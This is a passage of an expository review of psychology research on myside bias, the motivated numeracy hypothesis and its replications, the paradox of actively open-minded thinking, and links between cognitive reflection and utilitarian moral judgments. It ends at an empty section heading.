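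The third experiment in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) included "inconsistent" arguments, which put a point against the conclusion between points in its favour. In one example, the conclusion is that abortion should be legal. The first point is the harm to women who can't get an abortion, the next is that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable, and the last is women's right to control their own bodies.

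For each topic, Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument using essentially the same sentences, in a different order and with opposite conclusions. People gave higher ratings to the argument that matched their own politics. Both arguments contained the same evidence, so the evidence can't explain why people on the left and right disagreed.

The size of the bias depends on whose ratings and which arguments one compares. In the 2024 experiment, which had 152 participants, each step of agreement on a seven-point belief scale raised ratings by about 0.33 points on a six-point quality scale, so people at opposite ends of the belief scale differed by about 1.95 points. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. The difference between people at opposite ends of the belief scale was therefore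 2.5 times the first of these quality effects and 1.3 times the second. Two people one step on either side of neutral differed by only 0.65 points, less than either quality effect.

It is less clear whether belief also changes how well people tell good arguments from bad ones. Deans-Browne and Singmann's linear model gave no evidence that it did, while their signal detection analysis suggested that people discriminated better when they believed a claim more strongly. The same ratings could produce both results. Suppose good arguments score 0.8 points more than bad ones among both doubters and believers, but the standard deviation of the ratings is 1.2 for doubters and 0.9 for believers. A linear model would show the same gap in both groups. But d′ divides the gap by the standard deviation, so it would be 0.67 for doubters and 0.89 for believers.

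The 2024 experiment also found no effect of belief on discrimination, but it used a linear model too, so it doesn't settle the question. Neither analysis suggests that people are worse at telling good arguments from bad ones when they agree with the conclusion. As with syllogisms, agreement seems mainly to make them more lenient.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, tested whether myside bias could arise because an argument people agree with reminds them of further evidence, which they then credit to the argument. If so, they should later falsely remember reading that evidence. In a surprise memory test, the 112 participants showed this effect only for inconsistent arguments, and the effect was small. The researchers suggest that when an argument is too complex, people sometimes answer an easier question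 instead. For example, a tired evaluator might ask whether she agrees with an essay instead of whether its reasons support its conclusion.

### Able students are no less biased

In the 1980s, the psychologist David Perkins noticed that more intelligent people could think of more arguments about an issue, but intelligence was much less related to how many they gave against their own side. Later researchers found the same pattern using several other methods.

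Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, asked 112 undergraduates to write arguments for and against their own positions on three issues, including whether students should pay the full cost of their university education. The students wrote more arguments for their own side, and the size of this imbalance was unrelated to cognitive ability, need for cognition or actively open-minded thinking (AOT). The imbalance was smaller among students who had been at university longer. University may have taught them to consider the other side, but more biased students may also have been more likely to drop out.

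Macpherson and Stanovich (2007) had people write arguments and evaluate evidence. They reported "near zero correlations" between cognitive ability and myside bias in both tasks, according to The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example*. Bias in either task also had no statistically significant correlation with actively open-minded thinking (AOT) or need for cognition.

Stanovich and West (2007) compared groups of students who had different stakes in a factual question. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Eight such comparisons, with 1,484 students in all, gave very little evidence that students with higher cognitive ability were less biased.

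In 2008, the same two researchers reported three experiments with more than 1,200 participants. In some, students graded arguments about abortion or the legal drinking age that experts had judged to be about equally good. The students preferred arguments for their own side, and the more able students did so just as much. Which opinion a student held and how strongly they held it did predict the size of the bias.

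Another of their experiments tested myside bias outside moral and political disputes. American students read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78 percent of them thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51 percent of them thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in cognitive ability were just as biased as those below it.

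These results are consistent with able students doing better on the Argument Evaluation Test, because a person can judge arguments more accurately and still favour her own side. Klaczynski and colleagues showed this by asking people to criticize flawed experiments. People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms, whether or not they liked an experiment's result. But everyone was harder on experiments whose results they disliked, and the size of this bias was unrelated to verbal ability.

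### Narrow samples and missing warnings

Most of these participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the general population. This reduces correlations with ability, but it can't explain correlations near zero. If ability varied only 70 percent as much among the students as in the population, the standard correction would raise the correlation of .36 between SAT scores and the Argument Evaluation Test to .48, but it would raise a correlation of .05 only to .07. The students also evidently differed enough in ability to produce the .36 correlation.

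The instructions may affect myside bias more than cognitive ability does. In the abortion experiment, Stanovich and West asked students to grade other people's reasoning but, unlike researchers who use syllogisms, didn't tell them to set their own opinions aside. An able student may be capable of doing this but see no need to.

If this explanation is right, a warning to be objective should help better thinkers most. The Finnish study of 50 fallacies, which gave participants such a warning, offers some support. Better thinkers were less accepting of fallacies, mainly those for their own side (a correlation of −.39, compared with −.11 for the other side), so they treated the two sides more equally. But the study had no group without the warning, so the result could also be because the participants were adults of various ages or because all the arguments were bad.

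People remain biased even after a warning. The Finnish participants still rated their own side's fallacies much higher than the other side's. When Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues told people to rate arguments by how well the evidence supported the conclusion, ratings from people at opposite ends of the belief scale still differed by 1.2 points on average. Telling evaluators to be fair is worthwhile, but it won't make them impartial.

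### The paradox of open-minded thinking

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) should be the trait that best protects people against myside bias, because Baron defines it as a set of dispositions for avoiding that bias. Stanovich and Toplak call it a paradox that AOT questionnaires predict resistance to almost every other reasoning bias but not to this one. Several research groups have reported null results. For example, Eichmeier and Stenhouse (2019) found that AOT scores were unrelated to how much people favoured their own side when rating the strength of arguments.

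Kahan and Corbin (2016) found that liberals and conservatives who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) disagreed more about climate change than those who scored low. A later study found no such effect. Disagreement is only indirect evidence of bias, because people who read more about an issue may disagree more even if they judge each argument fairly.

The Finnish study shows the same paradox. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) judged fallacious arguments more harshly than others did, but by about the same amount for both sides, so they were hardly more even-handed.

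Stanovich and Toplak suggest that people can set aside ordinary beliefs but not convictions, which are beliefs with an emotional commitment. For example, most people would accept being told that roses are always brown on a planet otherwise just like Earth, but they would want to argue if told that people there consider the left-handed morally inferior.

They add that belief bias concerns testable beliefs, while myside bias concerns beliefs that facts alone can't settle. For example, people can check whether health care is the second largest item in the American federal budget, but not whether Americans spend too much on it. On this view, an open-minded person who encounters an argument against one of her convictions may not notice that she is judging it unfairly, or may notice but be unable to stop.

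Stanovich and West's own results show that myside bias isn't limited to untestable beliefs. Smokers and non-smokers disagreed about whether second-hand smoke is harmful, which is testable, and neither cognitive ability nor thinking dispositions made much difference. The smokers had a personal stake in the answer, so commitment seems to matter more than testability. Experiments with syllogisms also suggest this. Reflective people were less biased when the conclusions were about everyday facts, such as whether cats are animals, but in another study they were no less biased when the conclusions were political.

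Stanovich and Toplak also point out that people who are very biased on one issue aren't especially likely to be biased on another, while some issues reliably produce more bias than others. *Informal reasoning with and without the Internet* used Toplak and Stanovich's task and similarly found that the best predictors of performance were how strongly people felt about an issue and whether they had come across it before. No personal trait was a robust predictor.

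If people aren't consistently biased across issues, no trait can predict their bias well. If the biases a person shows on any two issues correlated only .05, an average over three issues would have a reliability of .14. Even if actively open-minded thinking had a true correlation of .50 with a general tendency towards bias, the observed correlation would be only about .18, and a study of 112 students would fail to detect it about half the time. The paradox may therefore arise more because people have hardly any general tendency towards myside bias to resist than because open-minded people fail to resist it.

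Baron's explanation is that people who agree with the items on an AOT questionnaire are endorsing a standard of good thinking, which they may meet most of the time but fall short of when they are strongly committed to a view. The wording of the items makes this easy to overlook, because a person who agrees that people should revise their beliefs in response to evidence may be thinking about which supermarket is better rather than how she voted in the last presidential election.

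Both explanations imply that people with high AOT scores should be less biased than others on issues they care little about, but not on issues they care deeply about. Most of the studies used divisive issues, so they tested only the second half of this prediction. To test both halves, researchers would have to measure how committed each person is to each claim.

Intellectual humility may be a better predictor. In *Stepping Outside the Echo Chamber*, Bowes, Costello and colleagues (2022) found that humbler people showed less political myside bias, on both the left and the right, in two samples of American adults. This is evidence against the view that no trait predicts the bias, and it shows that a self-report questionnaire can predict it. That may be because humility items are about how people treat their own views, whereas many AOT items are about how people in general should think. But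 humble people may hold weaker opinions, which would make them less biased without making them better at setting a conviction aside. In the Finnish results, humility also did not predict how evenly people treated the two sides once the researchers had controlled for the other traits.

### When it is reasonable to distrust an unwelcome argument

Some philosophers and psychologists argue that myside bias can be rational because a surprising claim is a reason to trust its source less. For example, if a woman's bathroom scales show that she has lost 20 kilos overnight, she should suspect the scales.

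Suppose a study reports that patients who are told about harmless mistakes avoid doctors afterwards. Two readers each think there is an 80 percent chance that the study is reliable, in which case its result is true. If it is unreliable, it is equally likely to report this result or the opposite one. Let p be how likely a reader thought the claim was before seeing the study. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, then implies:

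chance that the study is reliable = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2 × 0.5)

If the first reader thought the claim 90 percent likely, she should now consider the study 88 percent likely to be reliable. If the second thought the claim only 10 percent likely, she should lower her estimate of the study's reliability to 44 percent. Both readers reasoned correctly about the same study, and the second is right to rate it lower.

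This defence may partly explain the result about the cars. American students had probably seen many Ford Explorers without noticing that they were unusually dangerous, so they had some reason to doubt the statistic. They had no such experience with an unnamed German car.

There is some evidence that people reason roughly like this. In an experiment in Hill's *Learning Together Slowly* (2017), people learned political facts as "cautious Bayesians", changing their beliefs in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. *Reasoning about climate change* tested whether people use deliberation to defend their political side or to check whether arguments fit what they already believe. The results gave no distinctive support to the first theory and supported the second only for arguments against climate change. Deliberation had no significant effect on how people judged arguments on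 the other side.

However, the defence covers only some cases. A reader who distrusts a study must still give it some weight. Under Bayes' rule, the second reader in the example should raise her estimate that the claim is true from 10 to 50 percent, so the defence doesn't cover her if she dismisses the study and stays at 10 percent.

Her original estimate also has to rest on evidence. Stanovich and Toplak note that people get many of their convictions from parents and peers in childhood, before they can examine them. Someone who rejects evidence because of such a conviction may be relying on a belief she has never tested.

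The defence also doesn't justify looking for faults on only one side. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker as a result. A reader who hasn't checked an argument she agrees with has no grounds for rating it highly, even though it can make sense to check surprising claims more carefully.

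Trust in the source matters only when an argument depends on the source's word. Suppose an argument for disclosing medical mistakes is that patients can't get treatment for the effects of a mistake they don't know about. That argument is no less relevant or credible because a reader opposes disclosing the mistake. If an evaluator's task is to rate how well the reasons support the conclusion, her doubts about the conclusion shouldn't affect her rating.

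The reversible arguments are a harder case, because someone who thinks that a woman's right to control her body outweighs every other consideration could reasonably find that the same mixed evidence supports legal abortion better than a ban. But each argument still contains an unanswered point against its own conclusion, and a careful reader should rate it lower for that, whichever side she is on.

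## Whether numerical skill reduces or increases biased evaluation

Cognitive ability does little to reduce myside bias when people rate everyday arguments. Some researchers argue that numerical skill makes the bias worse on political questions. According to the motivated numeracy hypothesis, numerate people use their skill selectively to reach the conclusions their group favours. Most of the evidence for and against this hypothesis comes from a single puzzle with four numbers.

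### Four numbers and a tempting mistake

The puzzle is about whether gun control affects crime. One version, which appears in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, has these figures:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime was less likely to rise in cities with gun control. It rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control, or 74.8 percent, and in 107 of the 128 without it, or 83.6 percent. The raw counts give the opposite impression, because 223 is larger than both 107 and 75, the number of cities with gun control where crime did not rise. A reader who compares 223 with 107 makes much the same mistake as the hospital manager who counted lawsuits without asking how many patients had been told about a mistake.

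If a researcher swaps the two column headings, the same numbers support the opposite conclusion. Crime then fell in 74.8 percent of the cities with gun control and 83.6 percent of those without it. The researcher can also use the same numbers for patients who did or didn't use a new skin cream, and whose rash got better or worse. The arithmetic is identical, but hardly anyone has a political stake in skin cream. Comparing people's answers to the gun-control and skin-cream problems can therefore show how politics affects their use of the numerical skill they have.

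### The original experiment

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave each of 1,111 American adults one of four versions of a task, which concerned either skin cream or gun control and had its headings in one of two orders. They placed people on a left-right scale based on party and ideology, and measured numeracy with nine problems. Three of these were the CRT problems, so the scores reflected cognitive reflection as well as skill with numbers.

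The puzzle had two possible answers, and 59 percent of people chose the wrong one, more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Among the most numerate tenth, who had solved at least seven of the nine numeracy problems, 75 percent got the skin cream version right but only 57 percent got the gun control version right.

People's politics made no meaningful difference to their answers about skin cream, but made a large difference to their answers about gun control. People who had solved three numeracy problems were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer about gun control when it favoured their political side than when it went against it. Among people who had solved seven, the gap was 45 points.

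The gap grew because skill helped mainly when the correct answer was welcome. Numerate conservatives were then 21 points more accurate than less numerate ones, and numerate liberals were 32 points more accurate than their less numerate counterparts. When the correct answer was unwelcome, these advantages were only 3 and 11 points. Skill therefore added an average of about 27 points for welcome answers and 7 for unwelcome ones, which accounts for the extra 20 points.

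The 20-point estimate has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. The figures also come from a statistical model fitted to the whole sample. If the four versions went to groups of equal size, only about 55 of the most numerate tenth saw a table about gun control. The result was surprising and came from fairly few skilled people, so it needed to be replicated.

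### Why skill might widen the gap

Kahan and colleagues argue that some factual beliefs have come to mark membership in a group. One voter's opinion about gun control has practically no effect on crime, but she can lose friends, trust or even work if she holds an opinion her group rejects. It can therefore be in her interest to believe what her group believes, whatever the evidence. They call this identity-protective cognition. They think it affects only the few factual questions that divide cultural or political groups, which is why Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics work.

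The tempting answer to the puzzle is always wrong, so when the correct answer supports a reader's side, the tempting one favors the other side. Suppose a supporter of gun control sees the table above. Her first impression is that gun control increases crime, which she doesn't want to believe, so she looks again. If she is numerate, she works out the percentages and finds the answer she hoped for. An opponent of gun control likes the first impression and stops there, even if he is just as numerate. Less numerate supporters may also look again, but they are less likely to find the right comparison, so their answers differ less from those of less numerate opponents.

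This account fits particularly well with the finding that less numerate people did much worse than numerate ones when their party's answer was correct. If partisans had simply chosen that answer without looking at the numbers, both groups would have done equally well in those cases.

The rival theory is that people disagree about evidence because they misunderstand it. If so, numerate people on opposite sides should agree more. Instead, the gap between the sides grew with numeracy, which favoured identity protection over this theory. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* describes such data as an important part of Kahan's case.

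### A dispute about what counts as a replication

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, gave 76 students at Brown University nine problems each, some political and some neutral. The 55 students in the main analysis did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the more numerate students did better overall. But among students who solved the problems without help, the bias was about the same for the more numerate (25 points) as for the less numerate (26 points). Ballarini and Sloman wrote that they had "failed to replicate" the motivated numeracy effect.

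Kahan objected to that phrase. His emails with the two researchers appear in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Kahan argued that the sample was too small and varied too little in politics and numeracy to test his result. He also argued that casual readers would remember only the word "failed". Sloman replied that the study was a conceptual replication, meaning it tested the same hypothesis by a similar method, and that each student had solved several problems. He acknowledged that the sample included few conservatives. Gelman agreed with Kahan that the wording was wrong.

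In a guest post on Kahan's blog, the psychologist Mark Brandt (2017) similarly concludes that the study shows little about motivated numeracy either way. He points out that giving each student more problems helps researchers compare problems, but not different kinds of people. Only 1 percent of the students called themselves conservative. His conclusion seems fair, and Ballarini and Sloman themselves warned that their sample might be too small to detect the effect.

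Kahan and Peters set out these objections in *Rumors of the “Non-Replication” of the “Motivated Numeracy Effect” are Greatly Exaggerated* and reported their own successful replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) write in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that it had 1,596 participants, and add that replications by other laboratories are more persuasive. Kahan and his colleagues had asked for a faithful copy of the experiment with a large and varied sample, which was a reasonable demand and a test that their hypothesis could fail.

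### Three claims and the larger studies

Researchers use "motivated numeracy" for different findings, which makes it hard to count how many studies support or contradict it. Three claims need separate tests: that numerate people are more accurate, that people favour congenial results, and that numerical skill widens the gap between the two sides. Only the third distinguishes motivated numeracy from ordinary myside bias.

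Connor and colleagues gave 746 people, recruited as British or Dutch, a table about either skin cream or the effect of a strict immigration policy on radicalization. People did better on the immigration table when the result suited their worldview, so the researchers reported reproducing the "motivated numeracy effect". That name can be confusing, because they found no sign that the bias was larger among numerate people. The study had weaknesses as a test of whether the bias grows with numeracy. It had fewer than half of the planned 1,600 participants, and everyone spent ten minutes researching the topic before seeing the table. The numeracy test was also too easy to distinguish well among skilled people, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7.

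Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, ran the test closest to what Kahan had asked for. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel chosen at random to represent the American population, and checked with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data. Each person saw the original numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

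People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics. This gap did not grow or shrink with numerical skill, because more numerate people were more accurate by almost the same amount whether the result suited them (a coefficient of .111) or not (.110).

On gun control alone, the gap was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, the opposite of the original pattern. But only about 470 people saw that table, and the difference was not statistically significant. Taxation was the only issue on which the results leaned towards the original finding, and that result was not significant either.

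In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues used tables about skin cream and about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affects support for extremism. Their first experiment had 974 participants in the United Kingdom, but the main analysis included only the 323 who scored high or low on a questionnaire about authority, tradition and punishment.

| Study | People analysed | Numerate people more accurate | Congenial results favoured | Gap wider among the numerate |
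|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Yes, unless the result was unwelcome | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 | Yes | Yes | Not detected |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Slightly (46% against 40%) | Yes | Not detected |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Yes | Yes | Not detected |
| Gustafsson and colleagues, first experiment | 323 | Yes | Yes | Not detected |

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues also found that people favoured congenial results. Stagnaro and colleagues class the study's evidence on motivated numeracy as mixed, while other researchers describe the study as a failed replication. Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent replication of the original finding, in Australia, six failed replications and three studies with mixed results. The six include the study by Connor and colleagues, although Connor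 and colleagues say in their own summary that they reproduced the effect.

The evidence therefore still supports the claims about accuracy and congenial results, but not the claim that skill generally widens the gap. That claim could still hold for particular issues or groups, since the Australian study of climate change did find a wider gap among more skilled people. The bias itself may also be smaller than it first seemed. The 9.3 points in the American replication are far below the original 25 and 45, but the original figures are larger partly because they compared people well to the left or right of the average.

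Political topics can still make skill less useful. In the first experiment by Gustafsson and colleagues, highly numerate people answered 88.5 percent of questions about skin cream correctly, but only 68.3 percent of those about prayer rooms. The least numerate got 40.8 and 47.0 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The numerate group's advantage fell from 48 percentage points to 21. The researchers found no sign that this loss depended on which answer suited a person's politics, so it is better described as carelessness about political tables than as a larger bias.

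### Prior beliefs that look like motives

People can favour congenial results without wanting to protect anything, because it makes sense to check surprising results more carefully. For example, a supporter of gun control who has read that it reduces crime may look harder at a table that seems to show the opposite. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised this objection in 2021. Political identity and factual beliefs tend to go together, so researchers who record only participants' politics can mistake an effect of participants' beliefs for an effect of loyalty.

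Prior beliefs could also make the gap grow with numeracy, even if nobody is defending an identity. Suppose people recheck the table only when their first impression surprises them, and everyone who rechecks finds the right answer. If 60 percent of less numerate partisans share their party's usual belief about gun control, 60 percent of them will answer correctly when the result suits their party and 40 percent when it doesn't. If 80 percent of numerate partisans share it, the figures will be 80 and 20 percent, so the gap grows from 20 points to 60.

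The original data contain a hint that expectations matter. After accounting for politics and numeracy, Kahan and colleagues found that people were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that a gun ban increased crime than when it showed a decrease. They suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban not to work. But they classified people by party and ideology rather than by their existing beliefs about guns.

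Stagnaro and colleagues found that people were 6.1 points more likely to answer correctly when the result matched their prior beliefs about the topic. Controlling for those beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, so prior beliefs explained little of it. The researchers conclude that some form of motivated processing exists. That is plausible, but if their question measured beliefs imperfectly, controlling for the answers would remove only part of the effect of beliefs. Numerate people were also no more influenced by their prior beliefs than others were, and these data showed no widening gap that either theory would need to explain.

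A result from the British experiment is a further reason for caution. People who scored high on the questionnaire about authority and tradition were right 68 percent of the time when the skin cream helped, but only 36 percent when it did harm. This difference was twice as large as the one on prayer rooms, and political loyalty is unlikely to explain it. They may have expected a medical cream to work, or the result may be due to chance, since each group had only about 40 people.

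### Showing people the right comparison

Ballarini and Sloman tested whether numerate people use their skill only to defend their side. If they do, showing them the right comparison shouldn't help them accept an unwelcome result. Before answering, some students had to choose the best interpretation of the data from a list containing the correct comparison and some tempting mistakes. The more numerate students got 68 percent of the problems right with this list and 43 percent without it, and their bias fell from 25 points to 3.

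The less numerate students did worse with the options, at 13 percent correct compared with 28 percent without them. Their bias also fell, from 26 points to 11, but accuracy this low leaves little room for a difference between the two sides. With so few students, these results are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that numerate people sometimes overlook the right method and can recognize it when they see it.

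Making the arithmetic easier doesn't seem to be enough to prevent biased evaluation. Baker and colleagues varied the difficulty of the numbers in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*. According to Gustafsson and colleagues, people made fewer mistakes on the easy tables, but their bias was only slightly smaller. They still had to realize that they should compare proportions.

Gustafsson and colleagues tested two ways to help people interpret a table when they saw it a second time. In the first experiment, they added a paragraph that worked through the calculation. Accuracy rose from 53 to 63 percent, but the bias shrank only a little, perhaps because many people skipped the paragraph. In the second experiment, with 1,004 participants, they put the percentages in the table itself, and the bias fell substantially. Everyone received the help on the second attempt, so some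 of the improvement may have come from seeing the problem twice.

The same remedy could help someone evaluating the hospital manager's argument against honesty. The evidence is much harder to misread if she sees what percentage of each group of patients sued, and not just how many.

### Cognitive reflection and evidence in words

Moral arguments often contain no numbers, so it matters whether reflective people are also more biased when they judge evidence in words. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, reported that they are. In his experiment, people with higher CRT scores showed a stronger tendency to accept evidence that the other political side was more closed-minded and to dismiss evidence that their own side was. Kahan's explanation is that reflective people are better at noticing what evidence implies for their group and at finding reasons to reject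 it.

A preregistered study with a larger number of judgments suggests the opposite. In *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026), 504 people in the United Kingdom rated a total of 4,963 news messages. People favoured congenial messages on both political and non-political topics. The link between this bias and cognitive reflection was probably small. On political topics, the evidence leaned towards reflective people being less biased rather than more. The results for inhibition, or holding back a dominant response, were inconclusive.

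This study isn't wholly independent of the American replication, because Tappin worked on both. But its results match the research on political syllogisms, in which reflective people reasoned better overall and were no more or less biased than others.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) found a similar split for numeracy. More numerate people showed less bias when the researchers ignored its direction, but their attitudes biased their judgments towards their own side as much as other people's did. The researchers note that people may use numerical skill both to evaluate evidence objectively and to rationalize their existing beliefs, with the balance depending on the situation. If so, experiments that average over many people and topics could find no overall effect even though skill increases bias in some cases and reduces it in others.

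## How the trait measures correlate with moral, religious and political views

Numerate and reflective people don't generally seem more biased than others, but they may hold different opinions. People who score high on cognitive reflection are slightly more likely to approve of harming one person to save several. People who score high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) tend to be less religious and more liberal. Researchers disagree about whether careful thinking leads people to these views or the correlations have other causes, such as questionnaire wording.

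### Harming one person to save several

In a well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Approving of the push is a utilitarian judgment, because the harmful act produces the better total outcome. Rejecting it because killing is wrong is a deontological judgment, one based on a moral rule or duty.

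According to psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, people feel an immediate aversion to pushing the man, and some then override it by reasoning about the number of lives at stake. If this is right, the dilemma resembles the bat-and-ball problem, and people who do well on the CRT should make more utilitarian judgments.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, gave some people the CRT before a set of moral dilemmas, to make them more reflective, and gave others the dilemmas first. Those who took the CRT first approved more of the utilitarian option, with an average rating of 3.77 compared with 3.25, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Within that group, people who scored higher on the CRT also approved more of the utilitarian option. But the experiment had only 92 people, and the difference between the groups was barely statistically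 significant.

Later results are mixed. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* describes an experiment with 84 people in which those who took the CRT first approved slightly less (3.54 against 3.66). In a second report with the same title, covering about 300 people, taking the CRT first made no significant difference, and CRT scores correlated only .08 with approval. Paxton and colleagues repeated both of their findings with another dilemma, but they compared the two orders in only 17 people.

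Three short puzzles may be too few to change anyone's moral judgment, even if reflective people do judge differently. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, also found that the order of the test and the moral questions made no difference, but they found some correlations between people's test scores and their moral judgments. They used a longer CRT that included syllogisms, such as one about roses needing water.

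Their dilemmas were of two kinds. In number dilemmas, a harmful act saves more people than it hurts. For example, a factory can give all its employees a medicine that will kill 200 of them but stop a virus from killing 1,000. In rule dilemmas, breaking a rule leads to a better result. In one, a footballer with a broken hand will return to the game, and risk brain damage from another concussion, if his doctor mentions that a pin would let him play. The utilitarian answer is not to mention the pin. Baron and colleagues also wrote a questionnaire that asked, for instance, whether people should break a moral rule when following it makes things worse. The table shows how the answers correlated with scores on the longer CRT.

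| Study | People | Number dilemmas | Rule dilemmas | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | .25 | – | – |
| 2 | 82 | .05 | .23 | .21 |
| 3 | 104 | – | .16 | .03 |
| 4 | 96 | .16 | .24 | .40 |

A true correlation of about .2 between reflectiveness and utilitarian judgment would fit all six results for the dilemmas, because in a study of about 90 people, chance alone can move a correlation by .2 in either direction. With a correlation of .2, the more reflective of two people would be the more utilitarian one about 56 percent of the time. Baron and colleagues instead conclude that the correlation appears in some studies but not others.

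### Separating concern for outcomes from indifference to harm

A person who approves of pushing the man may care about the five people on the track, or she may not mind killing. Several studies have found that people with psychopathic traits approve of such sacrifices more often than other people do. A correlation between CRT scores and utilitarian judgment could therefore mean that reflective people think more about outcomes or that harm bothers them less.

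To tell these apart, Conway and Gawronski applied an existing method called process dissociation to moral dilemmas. They added dilemmas in which the harm isn't worth it. For example, people judge whether researchers may sacrifice animals to find a life-saving drug, and also whether they may do so to find a cosmetic for smooth skin. The method yields two scores:

U = share of harms rejected when harm doesn't pay − share rejected when it does

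D = share of harms rejected when harm does pay / (1 − U)

U measures how much outcomes affect a person's answers, and D measures how strongly she rejects harm for other reasons. The formulas assume that outcomes determine her answer in a share U of cases, where she accepts harm only if its benefits outweigh it. In the remaining cases, she rejects harm with probability D, whatever it would achieve. She therefore rejects U + (1 − U) × D of the harms that aren't outweighed by their benefits and (1 − U) × D of those that are. U is the difference between these rates, and D is the lower rate divided by 1 − U.

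| | Rejects harm that doesn't pay | Rejects harm that pays | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90% | 50% | .40 | .83 |
| Person B | 50% | 50% | .00 | .50 |

These two people would look equally utilitarian in a study that used only trolley dilemmas, since both accept half of the harms whose benefits outweigh them. But A accepts harm mostly when it does some good, while B accepts it just as often when the only benefit is a cosmetic.

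In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) first gave 1,236 people ordinary moral dilemmas and several measures of reasoning, including the CRT, need for cognition and AOT. The pooled result was inconclusive, because the data were only about two and a half times as likely if reasoning and utilitarian judgment were unrelated as if they were related.

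They then ran five process dissociation studies with a total of 2,125 people. They used the same measures and added games that distinguish people who plan ahead from those who repeat whatever worked last time. On average, better reasoners had higher U scores but no different D scores, meaning that they paid more attention to outcomes without being less averse to harm. The association with U was statistically significant for only some of the measures, and the studies weren't large enough to show which measure predicts U best.

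Patil and colleagues add that, in other studies using this method, psychopathic and similar traits were associated with low D scores, not with high U scores. Reflective people and callous people may therefore give the same answer to the trolley dilemma for different reasons. In a doctoral thesis, Simpson (2024) used a version of process dissociation that also included dilemmas about sacrificing oneself. People with higher CRT scores were more utilitarian about sacrificing themselves as well as others, which is hard to explain by a lack of concern for others.

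### Arithmetic and logic

The CRT requires arithmetic, and many dilemmas require at least comparing two numbers, such as five and one. Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs*, therefore measured arithmetic reflection, using tests such as the CRT, separately from logical reflection, using tests such as syllogisms. In two studies, people who did well on the arithmetic tests had higher U scores but not higher D scores, while people who did well on the logical tests had higher scores on both.

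A study that used only ordinary trolley dilemmas could miss the effect of logical reflection entirely. Suppose one person has a U of .40 and a D of .75. She rejects (1 − .40) × .75, or 45 percent, of the harms that would produce a better overall outcome. Someone better at logical reflection, with a U of .50 and a D of .90, rejects (1 − .50) × .90, which is also 45 percent. The second person gives more weight to both outcomes and not doing harm, but the study would find no difference between them.

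This could also help explain why Patil and colleagues' associations with D varied considerably across measures of reasoning, while those with U varied less. The associations with D averaged about zero.

In *Upon Reflection, Ep. 2*, Byrd suggests that people who give utilitarian answers may not be more reflective, only more influenced by mathematical information. In FSU's *Making sense of morality*, he says that people who reject causing harm may be thinking about the logical effects of a moral rule, while utilitarians think about harms and benefits. If so, both kinds of judgment are reflective.

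Comfort with arithmetic can't be the only reason for the link with utilitarian judgment. Logical reflection also predicted it, and Baron and colleagues found correlations of .16 to .24 with rule dilemmas, most of which don't involve comparing numbers of victims.

It is also debatable whether high scorers are utilitarians. *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?* (2015) calls the earlier evidence inconsistent and finds that the CRT predicts "moral minimalism", which is roughly the view that either choice in a dilemma is permissible and neither is required. A study that asked only whether saving the greater number was acceptable could not distinguish people with this view from utilitarians, who think it is required.

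### Is the utilitarian answer an afterthought?

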